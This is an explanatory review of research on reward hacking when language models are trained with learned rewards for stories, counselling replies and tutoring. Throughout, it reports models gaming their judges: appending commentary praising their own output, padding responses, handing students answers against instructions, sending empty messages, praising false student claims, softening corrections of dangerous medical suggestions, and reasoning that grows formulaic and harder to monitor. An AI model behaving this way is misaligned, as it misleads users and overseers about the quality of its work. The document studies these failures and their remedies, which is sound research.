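Training also changed the reasoning that the policy writes before each story, although the reward model never sees it. The share of these texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. The story depends on the reasoning before it, so training can reinforce any pattern in the reasoning that tends to lead to a high score. Mentioning the forum may have helped the policy write stories that forum members would upvote. Baldo and colleagues point out that people read such reasoning to monitor what a model is doing, and that this becomes harder if the reasoning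 becomes formulaic.

### A counsellor that begins with "Okay"

In the counselling experiment, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient. The prompts came from a private set of 10,000 conversation samples, and the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' annotations. For the external benchmark, MindEval, the policy holds ten-turn conversations with 50 simulated patients, and a judge rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

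MindEval scores followed the same pattern, peaking at 3.69 and ending at 3.37 while the reward rose. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In one published example, a patient says he smiled that day because he met his wife after her dentist's appointment and they had ice cream together. The trained policy calls this a fond memory, asks what she was like "on that first date", and then offers to talk about his family or something else instead. The reply sounds warm and gives the patient choices, but it misunderstands what he said.

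About half of the decline came from one criterion, which covers natural phrasing and the absence of repeated or formulaic language. Its score fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to an average of 2.52 over the last 50 steps, while the other four criteria each fell by 0.12 to 0.25. MindEval can detect this kind of repetition because its judge reads the whole conversation. GLM 5.2 was also the main judge here, but the decline doesn't depend on it. Two other language models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rated the same conversations, and their scores showed the same decline. No clinicians rated the conversations.

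Baldo and colleagues trained another policy on longer exchanges to test whether a reward model given the policy's earlier replies would score the fourth "Okay" lower. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each one using the conversation so far. MindEval still rose and then fell as the reward increased. Including the earlier replies helps only if the reward model has learned to penalise repetition, and the psychologists' data may have contained few conversations in which a counsellor repeated the same phrase.

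### Adding penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues proposed Dynalize, a remedy that looks for exploits during training. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 groups, each labelled with its score and whether it beat its group's average. It looks for faults in the higher-scoring rollouts, because training already discourages the lower-scoring ones. If it finds the same fault in at least two groups, it writes a penalty with a title and a short description. A second check discards the penalty if an existing one covers the same fault.

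A smaller and faster model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every new rollout against the active penalties. If the reward model gives a response the score $s$ and the response triggers $m$ of these penalties, training uses

$$r = s - \lambda m$$

The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so each fault subtracts half a point from a story's reward. Suppose one bear story scores 12 but shows three of the faults, and a plainer one scores 11 and shows none. The first story's reward falls to 10.5, so training favours the second. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 62% of readers would prefer a story that leads another by half a point. The method removes a penalty once no rollout in a step triggers it.

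Dynalize did better on both benchmarks, at its peak and at the end:

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 | Late reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (0–100) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |
| Counselling (1–6) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

The last column averages the scores before any deduction. For stories, the policy without penalties scores 1.26 points higher, which implies that readers would choose a typical story from it about 78% of the time. The other policy scores higher on EQ-Bench.

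The penalties also suggest what the LitBench score was rewarding. At step 15, GLM 5.2 flagged high-scoring stories with garbled fragments and stray Chinese characters in the middle of English sentences. At step 40 it flagged inflated stakes, citing a story in which a sheep is a "world anchor" that prevents the destruction of a continent. Later penalties covered villains who give up their beliefs after one short speech and plots that turn into the history of a global movement. Three penalties were for excessive length. None of the penalties mentions "galactic", although the one for inflated stakes comes close.

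GLM 5.2 had some help finding these faults. Its instructions list length inflation, stacked questions, formulaic openings and closings, and templated structure as typical tricks, and several of the penalties match that list. An exploit that is missing from the list, and that a language model doesn't recognise as a fault, could go unpenalised.

Dynalize also reacts only after a habit has appeared. The share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" grew as it had without penalties, until a penalty that covered it took effect. The most common faults then became less frequent but did not disappear. At the end of training, the average reply still had nearly two of the listed faults, compared with more than four for the policy trained on the reward model alone. The judge that applied the penalties also counted the faults, so the Dynalize policy may partly have learned to phrase its replies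 in ways that the judge misses.

Another weakness of the story comparison is that GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmark. Dynalize therefore trained the policy towards the judge's preferences, which may have inflated the 5.7-point gap at step 200 between the policies trained with and without penalties. This can't explain the decline in the run without penalties, because nothing from GLM 5.2 entered that run's training. The counselling results are less exposed to this problem, because Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also rated Dynalize higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training. Neither task has human ratings, and each comparison rests on one run per method.

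### Retraining the reward model

A team that knows which faults a reward model overrates could correct the reward model itself. Dynalize supplies a list of these faults and rollouts that show them. Baldo and colleagues used this material to make about 15,000 new pairs of counselling replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same prompt. The preferred reply triggered no penalties and had scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples and trained a new reward model.

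The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% before. A policy trained on it again improved on MindEval for a while and then got worse as its reward rose. When the researchers ran Dynalize with the new reward model, GLM 5.2 wrote 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the first set.

Many of the first penalties were for padding, whereas the new list includes replies such as "Night." that end a conversation in a single word. The corrective pairs may have led the reward model to overrate short replies. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears under that same title in both lists, and both also include replies that restate the patient's words before asking something. Retraining therefore seems to have introduced some new weaknesses without fully removing the old ones.

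The team's choice of pairs may have contributed to this. Every preferred reply had to score highly under the original reward model, so the new model also learned to reproduce any other mistakes the original made. The nearly identical accuracy shows only that retraining did not harm performance on the original kind of comparison.

### Stories that come with a justification

Writing longer stories is a well-known way to raise a learned score. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stranger one, in which the policy adds a note explaining how well its response meets the request. In one example, a user wants to comfort a friend after a break-up with a message that uses food as a metaphor and doesn't mention the break-up. The policy writes about soup that needs time to simmer, then adds commentary that the user could not send to the friend. In it, the policy analyses its metaphors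 and claims that the message strikes the balance between empathy and boundaries that emotionally intelligent communication requires.

The team, which works on Alibaba's Quark models, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had received no fine-tuning, mainly on Chinese writing tasks. One version used an ordinary reward model that gives each response a single score, known as a *scalar* reward. Its responses had a mean length of 1,872, of which 417 (about 22%) was explanation. Writing-Zero, the version trained with the team's own method, averaged 1,292, with 58 (about 4%) of explanation. A model trained only to imitate examples averaged 1,251, with 125 (about 10%) of explanation.

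Writing-Zero replaces the scalar reward with a *pairwise generative reward model*, a language model that reads two responses together. It writes criteria that suit the request, then a critique of both responses, then a score from 0 to 10 for each. To train it, Jia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write critiques of pairs that people had already compared. Claude scored the first response higher about 60% of the time, so the team showed it each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs where its choice matched the human one both times. They trained the reward model on these critiques, then on about 10,000 writing pairs, rewarding it whenever it scored the human choice higher.

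During the policy's training, a group of responses to one prompt supplies its own standard of comparison. The algorithm picks one response at random as the reference and has the reward model compare each response with it. If $S_i$ is the score of response $i$ and $S_{\text{ref}}$ that of the reference, the advantage is

$$A_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

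A story that beats the reference by 5 points gets the same credit as one that beats it by half a point, which limits how much a policy can gain in one update from an extreme exploit. An unusually good or bad reference would give nearly every response the same advantage, so the algorithm skips the prompt if at least 13 of 16 comparisons go the same way. Skipping it also helps when the reference wins or loses because the reward model is too sensitive to some superficial feature.

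The scalar reward model predicted human choices better than the pairwise model, but the policy trained on it scored lower. The scalar model agreed with people on 64.7% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise model, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On 211 of the team's own writing requests, the policy trained on the scalar reward scored 2.83, while Writing-Zero, trained with the pairwise model, scored 3.84. The team scored the responses with a separate reward model fitted to human judgements of responses to the same requests.

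Jia and colleagues noticed that some responses from the policy trained with the scalar reward had become largely unreadable gibberish. Yet this policy scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, a broad external writing benchmark, ahead of Writing-Zero (8.29) and DeepSeek-R1 (8.55). If the team had relied on WritingBench, it would have chosen the wrong policy.

The experiment can't show how much the pairwise reward helped, because the two policies also used different training algorithms. Much of the advantage may also depend on the starting point. When both methods started from a model that had already learned from examples, the scores on the team's requests were 3.69 and 3.93. Across 166 requests, people preferred the pairwise model's response 28 times and the scalar model's 18 times, with 120 ties. If the models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur nearly one time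 in five.

The added justifications are a clear case of reward hacking, because they help the score but are useless to the person who asked for a message. They don't show over-optimisation, because the team measured their length only in finished models, and the policy trained on the scalar reward still ended above its starting score of 1.23 on the team's requests.

### Better writing that ignores the instructions

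A story can also be well written and still not be what the user asked for. In *RLMR* (2025), Liao, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent give the example of a slogan for extreme sports equipment that must start with the letter X and have at most 15 words. In their illustration, a reward model gives 8.9 to a 13-word slogan that follows both rules and 9.0 to a 16-word slogan that breaks them. Training on that score alone would favour the second slogan.

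Their method combines two models. A writing reward model, trained on 200,000 human comparisons, scores quality. A second language model makes a checklist of the constraints in the request and marks the response as compliant only if it meets every one. The method then deducts the same penalty $\delta$ from every non-compliant response in the group, and makes it large enough that all of them end up below the group's average. For a group of $n$ responses with scores $r_i$, of which $k$ break a constraint, the penalty must be at least

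$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the non-compliant responses and $\gamma$ is how far below the new average that score must fall. Suppose three responses score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks a constraint, and $\gamma$ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4, so the scores become 8, 4 and 3, with an average of 5. Only the first response is now above average. The second still ranks above the third, which is compliant but dull, so quality still affects the reward.

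A fixed penalty could not guarantee this. With a penalty of 2 points, for example, the second response would still score 6, above the average of 5.67, so training would make it more likely. If every response in a group breaks a constraint, no penalty can help, so the method discards the group.

Liao and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four rewards and compared the results with the original model. ComplexBench tests how well a model follows requests that combine several constraints, and IFEval tests how well it follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word count.

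| Reward | WritingBench (0–10) | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.04% | 86.65% |

When the policy was trained on the writing score alone, its average response grew to more than 1,400 tokens, which makes it harder to respect a word limit. It reached the highest writing reward of any version, but its IFEval score fell below the original model's. Training on the constraint check alone made the policy better at following complex instructions but worse at writing. RLMR improved both writing and instruction following, and it scored higher on WritingBench than the policy trained on the writing score alone.

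People also compared responses to 200 requests. RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons with the writing-only policy and 33.5% of those with the policy trained on the simple average; the rest were ties or losses. RLMR also beat the simple average on most benchmarks for three other models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The exception was ComplexBench for the Llama-based model, where RLMR scored 52.35% and the average scored 53.91%.

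Liao and colleagues call the writing-only run classic reward hacking. Whether it was over-optimisation depends on what true quality includes. The people who supplied the 200,000 comparisons were supposed to consider instruction-following as well as style, so the writing reward should have reflected both. Instruction-following got worse as the reward rose, but WritingBench suggests that the prose improved. That is weak evidence, because a partly unreadable policy also scored highly on WritingBench. The human evaluation doesn't settle the question, because it compared RLMR with other trained policies, not the writing-only policy with the original model.

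Adding a constraint check protects only what the check covers. RLMR's checklist, for example, would not stop a policy from putting "galactic" in every story. A program could count the words in a slogan, but RLMR has a language model check the whole list, including some constraints on writing style. Checking style is another soft judgement that a policy could learn to exploit.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

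ChatGPT developed a habit much like the "galactic" stories. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026), it began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI examined the model's verbal habits and found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not alarmed until GPT-5.4, when use of these words jumped again.

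ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and most mentions of "goblin" came from the one called "Nerdy", whose prompt included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reported that mentions under this personality rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

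The prompt calls for playfulness but doesn't mention any creatures, so OpenAI suspected that training was the cause. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company examined.

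If the words had no effect on the reward, the figure should be near 50%. The comparison doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the reward, because responses that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. This distinction makes little difference to the policy, because training raises the probability of every token in a high-scoring response. A word that often appears in playful writing therefore becomes more common along with it. Nobody has published a similar comparison for "galactic", so its link to the reward is less certain than that of goblins.

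The habit then appeared in responses without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to responses with it. During training, goblin mentions without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as those with it. This is compatible with the heavy concentration of mentions in Nerdy responses. For example, if mentions rise from 20 to 200 per thousand responses with the prompt and from 0.2 to 2 without it, both grow tenfold, but most mentions still come from Nerdy responses.

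OpenAI describes a loop that could spread such a habit further. The reward favours playful responses, some of which mention goblins, so goblins become more common in rollouts. The company then reuses some rollouts as examples for later fine-tuning, and the next model learns the habit by imitation, without any reward. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

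*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied when a habit spreads beyond the prompt a model learned it under. The researchers taught small open models to mention goblins while following one of 15 system prompts, then tested them under the others. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". With some other training prompts, it remained mostly limited to the prompt used in training.

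To explain the difference, they measured, before any training, how far each prompt moved a model's internal state from its usual one. For the goblin habit and three others, the further a prompt moved the model, the more closely the habit stayed tied to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 0.59 for a Llama model with 8 billion.

On this account, a habit learned under a distinctive personality should spread less than one learned under a bland personality. But earlier training can weaken this effect. When Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned a model with no system prompt, even on an unrelated habit, whatever it later learned under another prompt spread more widely. Commercial models also go through several rounds of training, so something similar may have helped the goblin habit spread. The experiments taught this habit by imitation rather than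 through a reward, so they resemble the later part of OpenAI's loop more than its beginning.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered mentions of them out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reported that OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

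The goblins don't meet the definition of over-optimisation on the published evidence. OpenAI contrasts them with faults that show up as a sudden drop in an evaluation, and it reports no fall in quality. It also grants that a single "little goblin" could be charming. The complaints suggest that users tired of the repetition, but nobody measured whether the answers had become less accurate, useful or playful. The case shows that a reward for personality can create a habit its designers did not intend, and that the habit can continue after the personality is gone.

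In other cases, training for personality can lower quality. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models had error rates on consequential tasks 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They also agreed with false beliefs more often, particularly when the user expressed sadness. The researchers could detect the harm because they tested the models on questions with known answers before and after the fine-tuning.

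## What models learn from rewards for teaching

Good teaching is a soft quality, but in mathematics a program can check one of its results. A student attempts a problem before and after a lesson, and the difference estimates how much the lesson helped. Two of the projects below trained tutors on this kind of test, using another language model as the student. A tutor can raise the test result by telling the student the answer, although marked answers seem harder to exploit than a reward model's score for the tutor.

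Suppose a student model is trying to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One tutor asks for the sum of 1 and 100, then of 2 and 99, and leaves the rest to the student, which then gets the right answer in five of eight attempts. Another tutor gives the answer, 5,050. If the test repeats the problem and the student can still read the conversation, it copies the number and is right all eight times. The reward is the fraction of correct attempts, which is 0.625 for guiding and 1 for telling, so each update makes telling more likely.

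### A penalty for giving the answer away

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used this test and added a penalty for poor teaching. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to tutor an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using a method that later papers call TutorRL. They chose problems that the student solved between 1% and 60% of the time without help. After a conversation of up to 16 turns, the student attempted the same problem eight times with everything the tutor had said still in its context.

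A third model then judged the conversation under two sets of instructions, twice each. One set asked whether the tutor had revealed too much, and the other whether its messages were concise, natural and respectful. The reward was

$$r = s - \lambda(1 - a)$$

where $s$ is the share of correct attempts, $a$ is 1 if all four verdicts were favourable and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Requiring every verdict to be favourable is a strict form of ensemble.

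With $\lambda = 0.5$, telling the student that the answer is 5,050 earns 0.5, less than the 0.625 for guiding. On a harder problem, where guidance leads to only one correct attempt in eight, telling still earns 0.5 but guiding earns only 0.125. A small penalty therefore discourages telling on problems the student can nearly solve, but not on the hardest ones. Since $s$ can't exceed 1, telling earns less than guiding on every problem only if $\lambda$ is above 1 and the judge notices the telling.

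The table shows the results on 500 new problems. The teaching score comes from the MathTutorBench benchmark's reward model, which was not used in training.

| Tutor | Gain in the student's solve rate (points) | Dialogues that gave away the solution | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
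| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away nine in ten solutions, despite an instruction in its prompt never to reveal the answer. The student's measured gain tripled while the teaching score fell, a clear case of reward hacking. Heavier penalties mostly reduced how often the tutor gave away solutions, but they also reduced the student's gain. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues based the reward only on the judge's verdicts, leaving out student success, the tutor gave away 3.4% of solutions, but the student gained 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor.

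The figures between 0.75 and 1.25 don't follow a smooth trend, so small differences between settings are probably noise. Some telling also remained at weights above 1, where it should never have increased the reward. Either the training judge missed it, or the evaluation judge, which came from another model family, used a different standard for what counts as telling.

In one dialogue that the team published as an example of good guidance, the tutor appears to teach but gives the student a wrong answer. In the problem, someone presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the squaring key and gets 9. The number entered was therefore 81, and the intended result was 81², or 6,561. The tutor, trained with a weight of 0.75, says that the correct answer is 81. It then says "we're not giving the answer away", asks for the answer, and congratulates the student on having worked out 81 alone.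 Neither set of judge instructions includes a check that the mathematics is right. Only the student's test result could have lowered the reward for this lesson.

### Testing the student without the tutor's words

Two members of that team later changed the test. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) give the student a new problem that needs the same method as the one in the lesson, so repeating the old answer earns nothing. For example, if the lesson was about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, the test asks for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034, which is 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new problems and their answers, and the researchers kept a problem only if the model reached the same answer when it solved it again from scratch. This produced 8,671 pairs of problems.

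During the test, the student sees the conversation with every tutor message replaced by "(hidden)", so only what the student wrote can help it. A tutor that explains how to factorise a number earns no reward for the explanation unless the student writes down reasoning it can use again.

Finally, a dialogue has to pass two gates, each decided by a majority of three votes from a judge model. A dialogue fails the handover gate if the tutor states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves the student only arithmetic to do. Hints phrased as questions can also fail, since asking "what do you get when you factor out x?" counts as performing the step. A dialogue fails the correctness gate if the tutor says something false, confirms a student's mistake, or leaves a mistake uncorrected at the end.

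If $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the share of correct attempts at the new problem before the lesson and $p_{\text{post}}$ the share afterwards, the learning gain is

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}} & \text{if } p_{\text{post}} > p_{\text{pre}} \\[2mm] p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reward is −0.2 if the dialogue fails either gate. If it passes both, the reward is the gain $\Delta$, multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 when the gain is positive. This factor shrinks when the tutor's messages or private reasoning run too long.

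Take the prime-factor problem. The student solved the new version in 3 of 16 attempts before any lesson, which leaves 13 attempts to gain. Suppose it solves 9 of 16 afterwards. It has gained 6 of the possible 13, so $\Delta = 6/13 = 0.46$. Suppose also that the tutor sent three messages of 75, 100 and 225 tokens. The budget is 150 tokens per message, and a message of $t$ tokens above the budget counts for only

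$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{t - 150}{150}\right)^2}$$

of its length, which is 0.8 for the longest message. Weighted by length, the three messages average (75 + 100 + 0.8 × 225)/400 = 0.89. If the tutor's private reasoning stayed within its own budget of 512 tokens per turn, the reward is 0.46 × 0.89, or 0.41. Had the tutor given away the method in its opening message, the reward would have been −0.2, however well the student did on the test.

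### A habit that costs nothing

Without any gates, telling persists even when the test uses a new problem and hides the tutor's words. Macina and colleagues trained a tutor with 4 billion parameters using the full method, and three more versions with one part removed from each. The teaching score again comes from the MathTutorBench reward model, which compares the tutor's next message with what a human teacher wrote at the same point in a recorded dialogue.

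| Version | Learning gain | Handed over the solution | Teaching score | Preferred to the human teacher's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 7.92 | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 6.10 | 65% |
| Tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 6.48 | 65% |
| Test on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 5.25 | 56% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave the student the solution in 61% of dialogues, and the student's measured gain was about the same as with them. The student does about equally well whether it works out the method or copies it, because the masking does not remove what the student copies into its own messages. Much of the gain also comes from the student's attempts during the conversation, which help regardless of what the tutor does.

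A language model starts with a strong habit of answering questions, and training removes that habit only if it lowers the reward. If eight of 16 dialogues about one problem hand over the solution, eight don't, and all 16 produce a gain of 0.24, every advantage under GRPO is zero and the tutor's habits don't change. Real gains vary between dialogues, but if the variation is unrelated to handing over the solution, the updates for and against doing so cancel out on average. With the gates added, the eight dialogues that hand over the solution get −0.2, the average falls to 0.02, and the advantages become −1 for those dialogues and +1 for the other eight.

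The ablation can't show whether training strengthened this habit in the 4B tutor or only left it in place. The untrained model gave away only 17% of solutions, but 70% of its messages reached the student empty, and so revealed nothing, because its private reasoning had used up the token limit. More than a quarter of the messages from the version with the 13% figure in the table were also empty, so that version was not necessarily the least likely to give away solutions when it did reply. The team trained each version once, at one model size, and evaluated one checkpoint. The jump from 31% to 61% is too large to come from the choice of test problems, but another run could change the ranking of the teaching scores.

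The gates did not completely stop tutors from giving away solutions either. The 4B tutor still gave away nearly a third of them, compared with 5% to 7% for two of Google's Gemini models. The rate fell from 98% to 32% for a 14B tutor and stayed at 9% for a 27B tutor.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as telling, so a tutor that passes under one definition can fail badly under another. The untrained 7B model gave away 29% of solutions in the 2025 study but 93% in this one, where a TutorRL model gave away 83%. The newer study used a different judge and a rule that also forbids naming the method too early.

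During development, the team also found that tutors could raise the reward in ways the team had not anticipated. Some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put the answer into the student's own notes. Others sent empty messages and were rewarded for progress the student made unaided. The correctness gate now has rules against asking a student to recite the tutor's words and against failing to engage with the problem at all. Both rules depend on the judge recognising the trick.

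### Which teaching moves grew

The teaching scores rose most for the smaller models. The 4B tutor went from 2.08 to 7.92 and the 9B tutor from 3.02 to 8.29, though the untrained 4B model's empty messages may partly explain its low starting score. The 14B tutor barely changed (7.01 to 7.09). The 27B tutor rose from 8.34 to 9.04, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 7.63, but fell from 9.99 to 9.70 on another set of dialogues.

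The MathTutorBench reward model, which is also learned, may be a weak judge of teaching. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared its choices with those of experienced teachers on 300 pairs of tutoring dialogues. They matched on 50.7% of pairs, which is about chance. That test used whole dialogues, however, and the model may be more accurate on single messages.

More informative is a count of what the tutors actually did. Macina and colleagues had a model sort the messages of the 27B tutor into 13 kinds of teaching move, before and after training:

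| Teaching move | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify an answer | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The tutor explains less and supplies fewer answers because of the gates. The reward does not mention justification, but a student who has to justify an answer writes reasoning in its own messages, where it remains available for the test. The training prompt, which included the statement that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words, may also have contributed.

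Good teachers withdraw their support as a pupil improves, for instance by setting a problem to do alone. During training, the 27B tutor's use of such independent work fell to 0.0%. The benefits of independent work appear over many problems, but each training dialogue covered only one, so the reward couldn't measure them and the time spent never raised the score. This isn't reward hacking, because the tutor didn't exploit an error in the score.

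Prompting alone also produced some of the improvement. On simulated lessons that another model graded, training raised the 27B tutor's score for scaffolding, or well-judged support, from 0.60 to 0.96, and its score for rigour from 0.31 to 0.44. When the prompt stated the grading criteria, the untrained model scored 0.90 for scaffolding and 0.60 for rigour. Mahmoud and colleagues saw something similar when they showed an untrained medical model its rubric. Training was still useful because it made the behaviour the default.

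### Early diagnoses and softened corrections

*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to lead a group of medical students through simulated ward rounds by asking questions. Early experiments used a vague reward for general "education quality", and the model developed two bad habits.

When the reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor revealed the diagnosis early, which deprived the students of the chance to examine the evidence. The calculator tutor took the same shortcut. When the reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor became too agreeable and sometimes softened or skipped a correction after a student had proposed something dangerous. He and colleagues give no figures for how often either problem occurred.

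The final reward adds up scores for the structure of the response, the tutor's analysis of each student, and clinical accuracy and safety. If the score for factual correctness, safety or basic formatting is negative, a veto replaces the whole sum with −15, so a warm and well-structured message can't make up for dangerous advice. The veto applied to 8% to 12% of responses early in training and to fewer than 2% later.

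A GPT-4.1 judge rated the tutors out of 10 on new cases. Removing the veto lowered the rating for medical professionalism and safety from 8.26 to 6.92. The ratings for teaching strategy (8.33 to 8.30) and managing several students (8.41 to 8.39) barely changed, so someone who looked only at the teaching would have missed the drop in safety.

Under GRPO's usual scaling, which divides by the group's standard deviation, a veto this large shrinks the differences in advantage between safe responses. Suppose seven safe responses score between 4 and 6 and an eighth gets −15. The outlier inflates the standard deviation so much that the best safe response's advantage is only 0.3 higher than the worst's. Without the outlier, the gap would be about 2.6. Until vetoes become rare, the tutor mostly learns to avoid them and learns little about how to teach well.

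### Rewards for a tutor's manner

Many subjects have no answer that can be checked, so some teams reward how a tutor behaves. EduAlign does this by scoring helpfulness, personalisation and creativity, though it scores single answers rather than conversations.

Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, tested a simple reward for teaching in a small experiment. A judge model with 14 billion parameters gave each conversation one point for each of five qualities: managing cognitive load, inspiring active learning, deepening metacognition (the student's awareness of their own thinking), stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner. The tutor, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, began almost every message by praising the student and repeating what they had just said.

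In a published conversation about the Pythagorean theorem, the simulated student claims that the theorem gives the perimeter of any triangle from two of its sides. This is false, because the theorem holds only for right-angled triangles. The tutor replies "That's a great insight!" and says the same when the student guesses that the theorem must work for most triangles. Praise and repetition can be mistaken for encouragement and attention to the learner, and the five qualities do not include correctness. Tio and colleagues judged the tutor unfit for use by reading its conversations. They published no scores over the course of training, so it is unclear whether quality rose before it fell.

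They call such replies "agreeable inaccuracies" and suspect that rewards for encouragement make them more common, but their figures don't establish this. GPT-4.1 found 40 in the trained tutor's conversations, or 0.27 per 1,000 words, the lowest rate of the six models. The untrained model's rate was 1.47, but that comes from a single error in 679 words. Counting errors per word also lowers the rate for a tutor that pads its messages with praise.

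Chang and colleagues, at the University of Science and Technology of China and iFLYTEK, built a much more careful reward for teaching manner. Their reward model scores a complete dialogue on eight dimensions, including mathematical accuracy, not giving answers away, questioning, adapting to the student and emotional support. They trained it on 803,000 examples annotated by Gemini 3 Pro. On 300 pairs of dialogues that teachers compared, the model agreed with the teachers 82% of the time, but only 69% when the two dialogues were close in quality.

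They used it to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the results depend on the judge. The team's own reward model scored the trained tutor 92.9 out of 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 91.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in training the tutor, scored the tutor 84.2 and GPT-5.1 85.7. In blind comparisons of dialogues, teachers preferred GPT-5.1 in 52% of cases and the trained tutor in 38%. The two automatic judges' scores differed sharply on how well the tutor adapted to the student. The reward model scored it 1.3 points below GPT-5.1, and Gemini scored it 16.5 points below.

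The reward overstated the tutor's quality, but training still helped. The same teachers preferred the trained tutor in 64% of cases and its untrained version in 31%. This is stronger human evidence than there is for either project that rewarded student success, since both used models to judge their tutors. The teachers, like the reward, were judging how the lesson looked, so this kind of evidence suits a reward for manner.

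Reinforcement learning raised the training judge's score from 81.5 to 88.6, but the tutor also learned to exploit the judge with longer dialogues, which grew from an average of 6.8 rounds to 16.7. More rounds give a tutor more chances to ask for reflection and offer support. The team then added a mild length penalty, which shortened the dialogues to 6.9 rounds. It rounds each dimension's reward to one of five levels and lets extra turns reduce the reward only within its level. A dialogue at the top level with ten more turns than the shortest one drops from 0.90 to about 0.88. This small deduction matters because the method, like GRPO, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the rewards of dialogues at the same level differ only by length.

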